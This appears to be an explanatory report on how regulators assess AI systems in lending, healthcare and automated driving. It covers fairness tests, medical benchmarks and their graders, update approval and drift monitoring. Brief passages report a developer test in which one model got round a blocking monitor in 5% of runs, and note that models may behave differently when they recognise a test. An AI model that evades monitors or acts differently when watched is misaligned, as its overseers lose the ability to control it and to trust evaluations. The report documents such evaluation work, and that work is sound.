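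US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Removing race from a model's inputs addresses the most direct kind of disparate treatment but may do little about disparate impact, because postcode or type of employment can carry some of the same information.

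Common fairness measures can conflict even when a model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and sorts them into a low-risk and a high-risk band. In both groups, 5% of applicants in the low-risk band would default, as would 30% of those in the high-risk band. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
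| Applicants in the high-risk band (refused) | 200 | 600 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Applicants who would have repaid | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, refused | 140 (16%) | 420 (53%) |

The model is fair in the sense of being calibrated, because a given score means the same thing in both groups. But a reliable applicant in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Group B's approval rate is half of group A's, far below the four-fifths ratio that American employment regulators use as a warning sign and some lenders have adopted. When groups have different default rates, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both calibration and the rates of wrong decisions, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

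Validators often look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that is almost as accurate but has a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. If one version has an AUROC of 0.780 and an approval ratio of 0.70, and another has an AUROC of 0.775 and a ratio of 0.82, many people would think the smaller gap worth the slight loss of accuracy. For most loans other than mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so they estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in those estimates tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

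The federal government has largely stopped pressing lenders to run such tests. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the OCC removed the subject from its examinations that July. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed stating that the Act does not cover disparate impact. In August 2026 the OCC announced that it was withdrawing a statement on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that have had trouble getting credit.

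Other sources of liability are harder for federal agencies to remove. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. States also have their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that its AI underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A national lender therefore still has good reason to test its models for disparate impact, but federal examiners are unlikely to check how well it does so.

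Model risk guidance does not fill this gap. SR 26-2 defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and wrongly refusing 420 reliable people may cost a large bank very little. The regulators' older credit scoring bulletin, which they withdrew the same day, included an appendix on compliance issues as well as financial safety. From December 2027, European lenders will have binding duties on harm to applicants.

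### Guidance elsewhere, and for American insurers

Other financial regulators also examine the firm, but they draw the boundaries differently.

| Guidance | Firms covered | Treatment of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Includes conventional machine learning; excludes generative AI and agents | In use since 17 April 2026 |
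| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital | Covers AI within general principles for models | In effect since 17 May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model | Final; takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Covers AI specifically, including generative AI and agents | Draft issued for consultation in November 2025, with a proposed 12-month transition |
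| US state insurance regulators, AI evaluation tool | Insurers | Covers AI systems and their data | Pilot in a dozen states, begun in early 2026 |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to name a senior manager who is responsible for model risk, which gives the supervisor one person to question. It also asks them to consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations that are not models. SR 26-2 excludes such calculations. Canada's guideline will apply more broadly, covering small lenders and insurers, though with less demanding expectations where the risk is low.

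In the United States, the states regulate insurers, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023 the association adopted a model bulletin asking insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI. Examiners can check this with the association's evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires about how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risk and where their data come from. The tool has no pass mark for accuracy or fairness. A numerical test would be especially slow in life insurance, where an insurer may wait decades to learn whether it charged the right price.

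State bank examiners have taken the same approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them too small to fall under SR 26-2. A shared questionnaire helps examiners notice when a bank has no inventory of its models, but they can't use it to tell whether one bank's model is less accurate than another's.

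The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, consulted on a draft set of AI practices until 22 July 2026. InvestmentNews' *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked where the draft might be too rigid for firms of different sizes and risk levels.

### Separate validation and shared errors

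Bowman's argument is quite strong for models that a bank builds for its own customers. A rural bank that lends to farmers and a company that issues credit cards to students have different borrowers and different losses, so a supervisor would learn little about either from a single minimum AUROC. A bank's model may even have a low AUROC because its customers differ little in risk. Local validators can also notice things that no national test would include, such as the careless broker.

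The argument is much weaker when many lenders buy the same model. Suppose 50 small lenders use one vendor's score, which gives self-employed borrowers a 5% risk of default when the true figure is 7%. Each lender has 40 such loans, so it expects two defaults and gets about three, a difference nobody would investigate. Together the lenders have 2,000 loans, with 100 expected defaults and about 140 actual ones. If the loans are independent, an excess of that size would almost never happen by chance. Testing the pooled loans would therefore easily reveal an error that every lender could miss, even if each validated the model competently.

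Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider the combined risk when several of its own models share data or assumptions, but the guidance doesn't cover the combined risk when several banks share a model. Its $30 billion threshold makes this gap worse, because the small banks below it are the least able to build their own models and so the most likely to buy them. The agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers in September 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that they were still collecting comments in November.

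A common test would have drawbacks. Lenders would have to share loan results without exposing their customers, and a vendor could tune its model to the test. Banks might also stop checking a model once it had passed. And if most lenders switched to the model that scored best, its errors would spread further than if they used different models.

The shared part can still be tested in common. The Basel back-test already applies one method and one set of thresholds to each bank's own portfolio, so a common test can take context into account. A supervisor could similarly specify how lenders count predicted and actual defaults on a vendor's score, then pool the counts, while each bank remained responsible for deciding whether the score suits its customers. The regulators already supervise services that large technology providers sell to community banks, and they issued a statement on how they do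 so on the day they proposed the new supplier guidance.

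## Assessing general-purpose AI models used in regulated work

Companies build general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, into products that do many different jobs, whereas lenders that buy the same credit score all use it for the same job. A hospital might use a model to draft discharge letters while a bank uses the same one to answer complaints. Until someone specifies the model's intended use, an assessor has no standard to judge it against.

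### Why methods built for one use fit badly

A few hundred patients can represent the inputs of IDx-DR fairly well, but nobody can list everything hospital staff will type into a discharge-letter assistant. Someone also has to read and judge each letter it writes, because two good letters about the same patient may have hardly a sentence in common and so can't be marked against an answer key.

The hospital's own instructions also change what the model does. If the hospital tells it to keep letters under 200 words, the model may drop a warning about a drug interaction that it included when the supplier tested it without a limit. Connecting the model to a drug database would change its behaviour again. Tests should therefore cover the model together with its prompt, tools and settings.

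The supplier may then change the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* describes new versions of models whose earlier versions stayed in some of the company's products. OpenAI tells the two apart by month of release, July or August. A hospital file that recorded only "tested with GPT-5.6 Sol" would not show which version the hospital had tested.

### From a task to a score

Evaluators usually begin by naming the task. MedHELM, a Stanford-led collection of medical tests for language models, is built on a list of 121 tasks, such as writing progress notes and generating billing codes. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed a first version of the list and suggested changes. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the collection has 37 benchmarks, but 15 of its 22 task groups have only one each.

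The next step is to collect realistic cases. Language models score about 99% on questions from medical licensing exams, but those questions present the relevant facts neatly, while real records are long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests models on long, fragmented records like those staff review for insurance claims. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of 43.9%. The tests are scored differently, so the size of the gap means little, but an insurer would learn much more from *MLCR-AA*. MedHELM keeps 14 of its datasets private, partly to protect patients and partly to prevent developers from training on them.

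Evaluators then write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics by 262 physicians who have worked in 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The criteria include accuracy, communication and referring people for care when needed, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Harmful statements lose points. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (*TheraAgent*, 2026).

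In an invented example, a user writes that her father's face is drooping on one side and asks whether he should lie down. The rubric gives 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the symptoms began and 5 for explaining that this may be a stroke. It subtracts 8 for suggesting aspirin, which could make a bleeding stroke worse. A reply that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. A reply that does all three but also suggests aspirin scores 12 out of 20, or 60%.

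A more dangerous reply can earn a higher total score than a safer one, and averaging over thousands of conversations would hide this. An assessor should therefore make a few criteria compulsory and measure how often the model fails them, regardless of its total score. The assessor can then compare this failure rate with a limit in the usual way.

Evaluators repeat each question to see how much the answers vary. A patient gets only one answer, so hospitals should consider how bad the worst answers are. When HealthBench was released in 2025, the worst-case performance of the models it tested was about a third below their average, and they were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

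### Current scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores higher than its predecessors on most versions of HealthBench. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell shows the score adjusted for answer length, followed by the unadjusted score in brackets.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
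| HealthBench Professional (tasks for clinicians) | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |

The length adjustment is needed because longer answers have more chances to earn points. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points. On the original HealthBench, the adjustment changes which model comes first. GPT-5.5 beats Astra by 1.5 points without it and loses by 1.8 points with it.

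Astra scores 95.5 on one version of HealthBench and 36.6 on another, so a rule that required "80% on HealthBench" would be meaningless unless it named the version. The rule would also have to specify the settings. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI now thinks the original test is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise, and recommends the Professional version instead.

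The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors' written answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, even with unlimited time and internet access, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to find the models' weaknesses, which if anything should have favoured the doctors taking the test. But the rubric rewards complete written answers, and a busy doctor may reply to a colleague in two sentences. The result is good evidence that the model writes fuller answers, but weaker evidence that patients would do better with it.

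### Checking the grader

Grading thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow, so evaluators commonly use other language models as graders. MedHELM uses a jury of three, which rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury's ratings, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers using the same criteria. MedHELM measured agreement between the jury and the clinicians with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

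The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' average agreement with one another was 0.43. An earlier version of *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives confidence intervals of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians, which do not support the journal article's description of the jury as "beating" clinician agreement. For clinical notes alone, the jury did worse than the clinicians (0.31 against 0.46). A simple automatic measure of how similar an answer's meaning is to a reference text scored 0.44 overall, almost as well as the jury.

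A deeper problem is that the clinicians agreed so little with one another. If two doctors give the same letter very different marks, a grader that matches their average may be no help in identifying which letters are safe. Swapping the models on the jury changed the results only slightly, which shows consistency but doesn't establish construct validity, because three similar models can miss the same mistake.

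A hospital could test the grader more directly by planting errors. It might take 100 good discharge letters, change a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in each, and see how many the grader catches. If it catches 80 and raises no false alarms, a measured error rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 2.5% for errors of this kind. The test requires no agreement about style, and any hospital with a pharmacist could do it in a few days.

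The grading method also affects which tasks look easy. In MedHELM, DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.89 on communicating with patients and 0.61 on administration. The jury grades most of the patient communication tasks, and its average clarity ratings were all above 4.7 out of 5. Many administrative tasks have one correct answer, and answers that are close get no credit. The model may be worse at billing codes than at writing to patients, but the two averages cannot show by how much.

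### Whether good scores predict good use

The best evidence on this question comes from a randomised study at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever that person would normally use, such as a search engine.

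When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the models' medical knowledge did not reach the participants. Participants left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several, they often failed to pick it. Bean, Payne and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and were poor predictors of how people would do. This is a problem for evaluators, because simulated users are the cheapest way to test a conversation.

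The study is limited because its participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill themselves, and because its models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out. HealthBench cannot settle this, because the model writes only one reply to each conversation and the benchmark does not measure whether the person understood it.

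Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, seems to point the other way. MAI-DxO works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

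The two studies are compatible, because MAI-DxO did not have to work through an untrained person, and the models in the Oxford study also did well when they received the whole scenario. Simulated cases also leave out much of medical practice. The answers come from a written record, so no frightened patient forgets to mention a drug or has to be persuaded to have a test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the version of the work that Nori and colleagues published in 2025, used another language model to hold the case file and make up plausible results for any test the file did not contain. All 304 cases came from the journal and none of the patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

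MAI-DxO's results are strong evidence of diagnostic ability and a good reason to run a trial in clinics. A hospital still needs to know whether its own doctors would catch the system's mistakes or stop thinking for themselves when they use it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a realistic simulation is an imperfect guide to its behaviour in practice.

### What public benchmarks leave out

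The EU's AI Act also puts duties on the suppliers of general-purpose models themselves. Suppliers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic" risks, meaning severe harms on an EU-wide scale, and a code of practice lists what they should consider. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how far well-known public benchmarks cover that list. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the code's categories of capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

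On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. A question could count towards more than one category. There were 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and five on autonomy. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research, and none covered collusion or conflict between AI systems.

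The exact percentages are not very reliable. The largest benchmark, a set of exam questions called MMLU, contributed its full download of 115,700 questions, but about 100,000 of those are training questions from other sources that developers do not use for scoring. The sorting model also put 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, under "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways" and the same number under hallucination, which looks like a labelling fault. Prandi and colleagues checked the sorting against human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement. But if only 31 questions in the whole collection concern hacking, a sample of that size would probably contain none, so the check provides almost no evidence about the rare categories.

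The zeros are easier to believe, since one would not expect an exam in history and law to test whether a model can copy itself. But they partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, because Prandi and colleagues left out specialised tests, including one on biological threats that two of the five developers they reviewed had used. Developers have since published more. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports a test of whether models try to get round a monitor that has blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI designed, ran and graded the test itself, so the test does not give regulators a common method.

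A supplier can show a bank or hospital results from thousands of bias questions that cover only a narrow range of bias. In the mapped collection, 96.4% of the bias questions came from a single benchmark about stereotypes. None of them would show whether a bank's complaints assistant offers smaller refunds to customers who write poor English, so the bank has to test that itself.

### What regulators do now

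The FDA decides whether software is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do. A model that a company sells as a tool for diagnosing heart attacks is a device, but the same model offered as a chatbot for questions on any subject does not become one merely because some people ask it about chest pain.

In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must advise health professionals, and must let them review the reasons for its advice without relying mainly on the software. A tool that suggests three antibiotics to a doctor and shows the guidelines behind each could qualify, but one that reads an X-ray or advises patients directly could not.

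In January 2026, the FDA relaxed *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its guidance on this exception. It said it would generally not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The last condition, that the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation, is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model can produce a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not describe what led to the answer. Sources that the doctor can open and read are a better basis for review. An assessor could also test whether doctors notice a wrong recommendation when it comes with plausible reasons.

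The FDA is still deciding what evidence to ask for when generative AI counts as a medical device. In November 2025, its advisers discussed chatbots that treat mental illness, a use for which the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Until the FDA issues its planned draft guidance, makers must rely on its general advice for AI devices and on talks with its staff.

Some financial regulators observe AI systems in use. Under the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing scheme, firms that are ready to launch an AI product try it in real markets while discussing their test methods with the regulator and its technical partner. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has run a sandbox for generative AI since 2024, and its first round covered 15 uses at ten banks. American bank regulators' model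 risk guidance, SR 26-2, has no equivalent because it excludes generative AI.

Live testing addresses the weakness the Oxford study found, because real customers ask the questions and act on the answers. It is poor at finding rare harms. A bank's assistant could handle 3,000 conversations in testing without a harmful answer and still give 1,000 people harmful advice in a year of a million conversations. A place in the scheme is not a certificate, and the firm remains responsible for following the rules.

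### Cars that take instructions

Similar models are also being studied for driving. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and words into driving commands, so a passenger can tell the car what to do. The passenger may ask for something dangerous, such as reversing when a child is behind the car, which is a hazard that ordinary automated driving does not have.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAISE, a way to build a safety case for such systems. The developer first lists what the car might be doing, such as overtaking, reversing or crossing a junction, and works out how a bad instruction could cause harm in each situation. RAISE goes beyond a standard hazard analysis by also having the developer record what should happen when the instruction is safe. The safety case then has two main branches about instructions,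 one to show that the system rejects dangerous ones and the other to show that it accepts safe ones. The second branch is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be unusable.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a research system that drives with a camera in a simulator. Their safety case outlines what a developer would need to show, but a regulator could not use it to approve a car for real roads. They plan to cover ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions later, which are the most likely to cause problems.

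The two branches do suggest a test with an objective answer. Suppose a left turn across traffic takes four seconds and an oncoming car is travelling at 10 metres per second. If the car is 30 metres away, it arrives in three seconds, so the system must refuse to turn. If it is 80 metres away, it arrives in eight seconds, and the system can normally accept. A tester could repeat both cases with "turn left", "take this one" and "go now, I'm late for a flight" to check that the decision depends on the distance and not the wording.

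### What should a regulator approve?

A regulator could approve only the finished application. The main argument for this is that harm depends on use. A model that is good enough to draft letters for a doctor to check may be far too unreliable to advise patients at night, and only a test of the whole product, with its prompt and its users, can show whether it is reliable enough for its use. The strongest objection is that the company that builds the application often cannot see the model's training data or notice a fault that affects everyone using the model. If 200 hospitals built on one model, they could all miss the same rare error, as lenders that share a credit score could, and each would repeat much of the same work.

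Certifying the underlying model once would avoid that. The supplier has the access, staff and money to test the model thoroughly, and can fix a fault once for every product that uses it. Testing need not be expensive, since running all of MedHELM's tests cost between $805 and $1,850 per model. The objection is that a certificate needs a specific claim, and "safe for general use" is too vague to test. The same model can do well at one medical task and badly at another, and the hospital's 200-word limit could invalidate a result that was sound when the supplier obtained it. Buyers would probably also assume the certificate covered whatever they wanted to do.

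Testing both the model and the application lets each party test what it can see. The supplier would test for faults that do not depend on the use, such as ignoring instructions or inventing sources, and publish the results for a named version. The application's maker would test the task with real users. EU law already divides the duties roughly this way. Model suppliers must give information to the companies that build on their models, and high-risk applications face their own requirements. The danger is that each side relies on the other to do the testing. A supplier may say that medical accuracy is the hospital's responsibility, while the hospital assumes that a model with good HealthBench scores must have been checked for wrong doses.

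This third option is still the best of the three, as long as the supplier's results count as evidence and not as approval. The hospital's file could list the supplier results it relies on, the model version they describe, and the hospital's own tests for everything else. If neither the supplier's file nor the hospital's contained a test for wrong doses, an assessor would know that nobody had done one.

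## Updates, monitoring and withdrawal after approval

A hospital's test results for a language model go out of date when the supplier releases a new version. They can also go out of date while the software stays the same, if the patients or the hospital's routines change. Every approval can become outdated in these two ways. Changes outside the software include a clinic buying a new camera, a city closing a lane, or a recession making reliable borrowers miss payments. Regulators can review a planned update in advance, but someone has to notice an outside change before they can respond to it.

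### Approving updates in advance

An American device maker must generally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have that effect. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its original application, so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain, and the agency updated it in August 2025.

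The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change and states whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. If a new version misses its criteria and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and keep the version off the market.

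A plan cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA gives hypothetical examples of where the limits lie:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones with suitable cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
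| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Finding collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the plan lists the change, but the maker could not test it as agreed. A maker that departs from its plan generally puts an illegal product on the market, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

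### An acceptance rule at work

Suppose the maker of the intensive-care alarm wants fewer false alarms. The maker's plan allows a retrained version if false alarms fall significantly and the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity stays above −3 percentage points. The maker tests both versions on 1,000 episodes in which a patient became unstable. The original catches 900. The new version misses 30 of those but catches 20 that the original missed, so it catches 890 in total.

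The change in sensitivity is −1 point. Because both versions faced the same episodes, its standard error depends mainly on the 50 episodes where they disagreed:

standard error = √(50 − 10²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.7 percentage points

The interval runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points, so the new version passes if its false alarms have also fallen. With only 200 episodes and the same rates, the interval would run from −4.1 to +2.1 points, and the maker could not release the new version. A maker that wants to release frequent updates therefore needs a large test set.

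In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one. This prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each product only has to match its predecessor. If every retraining lost one point, the third retrained version would be three points below the original and fail.

An update to Fibresolve shows how much the result of a comparison depends on the margin. The software looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, in CT scans, and its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, a change of +3.6 points (95% interval −1.2 to +9.1). The plan allowed a margin of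 −10 points, so the new version passed easily. It also passed on specificity.

A margin of ten percentage points is loose for software that finds only 41% of cases. An update that found one new patient but missed five the earlier version had found would probably have stayed within it. However, the plan also required the company to show that sensitivity was above 30%, and finding 30 of the 83 patients would not have been enough to show that. The fixed minimum therefore protected patients more than the comparison did.

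The company, whose staff took part in the study, used the same 300 patients as in the original validation. This makes the comparison precise, but the test set becomes less trustworthy each time developers learn how a version performed on it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not a new external validation. Reusing the same patients seems reasonable for a small update, but after five or six updates the FDA would have good reason to ask for new ones.

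Few makers of AI medical devices use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers at Washington University found them in 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the plans reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The researchers could not identify why so few makers use them.

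The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the original assessment, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The proposed reform of EU device law would also add change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment now often leads makers to sell models that never change. It also says that a plan helps only with changes the maker can foresee, which is a serious limit for new kinds of software.

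### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance after deployment. Changes in inputs are easier to detect because nobody has to wait for outcomes. Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each of several bins now (p) with the share when the bank built the model (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here is an invented example for a credit score:

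| Risk band | Share at development (q) | Share now (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.120 |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little has changed, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher indicates a major shift. These limits are not adjusted for sample size. With ten bins and 100 applicants in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of almost 0.2, so a small lender could investigate false alarms every month.

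A high PSI does not show that the model has become worse, because the bank may have advertised to riskier customers, whom the model still scores correctly. PSI can also stay at zero when the model has become less accurate. Suppose the shares in the three bands stay at 60%, 30% and 10%, but a factory closes and defaults rise from 40 to 60 per 1,000 loans. The applicants' data look the same, but the relationship between those data and repayment has changed. The bank can detect this only from loan outcomes, which arrive late.

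Hospitals have the same problem, because they often never learn the correct diagnosis of a patient the software cleared. Suppose the sensitivity of retinal software falls from 87% to 77% at one clinic. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an expert would need to examine about 80 patients with the disease. A clinic that screens 100 people a month, ten of whom have the disease, would take eight months to see that many. The expert would have to grade the photographs of all 800 people screened in that time, because the missed cases are among those the software cleared.

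Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a decline in performance can go unnoticed for months. Eighty clinics could find a shared fault within days by pooling their results, but pooling would hide a fault that affected only one of them.

### The FDA's request for comment

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions, but its database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy because that is not a reportable event, according to *AEGIS*. In its 2025 *Request For Public Comment*, the agency asked how to better detect such declines and conceded that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

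The agency asked which measures companies and hospitals use, where their data come from, and what triggers a closer investigation. It also asked how they divide the work between experts and automatic checks, and how users' habits affect performance over time. It wanted methods already in use on a large scale. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

The FDA's request for public comment stated that it proposed no new policy, and its practical results have been modest. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 had already encouraged makers to plan their monitoring. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, thought the FDA might later require such plans in applications. In August 2026 the FDA asked about monitoring again, this time for generative AI, in a discussion paper that drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA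 regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

The most concrete step came in December 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has contracted for a system to track AI devices in use. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, is to develop it. Yesil notes that regulators had no central way to track the more than 1,600 devices already authorised. The system will need patients' correct diagnoses as well as data on how often hospitals use each device, or it will have the same blind spot as the PSI.

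### Reports from the road

Driving failures are often easier to see than a missed diagnosis, and the new UN rules for automated driving depend heavily on reports of such failures. According to UNECE, Japan's representative said in presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The draft guidance of May 2026 includes templates for manufacturers' reports and thresholds for deciding which occurrences are critical.

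Reporting thresholds affect which incidents authorities notice. If manufacturers had to report only crashes, an authority would not learn about a car that stopped 20 centimetres from a cyclist. If they had to report every hard stop, the authority's staff might overlook the important cases. Authorities also need manufacturers to use the same definitions, or a manufacturer that reports more carefully will appear to have more dangerous cars.

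The United States has required crash reports since 2021, under an order from NHTSA. Before that, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news reports, the police or the companies themselves. An amended order took effect in June 2025. From then until the end of the year, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems, which help with steering and speed but leave a person responsible. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls across both kinds of system.

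This is good evidence that the reports help NHTSA find defects. They do not show how safe the cars are without data on miles driven. The two totals also do not show that driver assistance is more dangerous, since far more cars have it.

The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. It also ended duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly reports from companies that had no crashes. These changes save work, but they make it harder to compare crash numbers before and after June 2025. Without monthly reports of zero crashes, NHTSA is also less likely to notice when a company fails to report a crash. The agency is preparing a rule to make crash reporting part of its permanent regulations.

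### Waymo and human drivers

Crash reports can support a safety comparison when crashes are counted per mile driven. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo did this in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and compared their rate with human crash rates from official crash records, matched by location, road type and vehicle type.

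Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with airbag deployments were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 types of crash.

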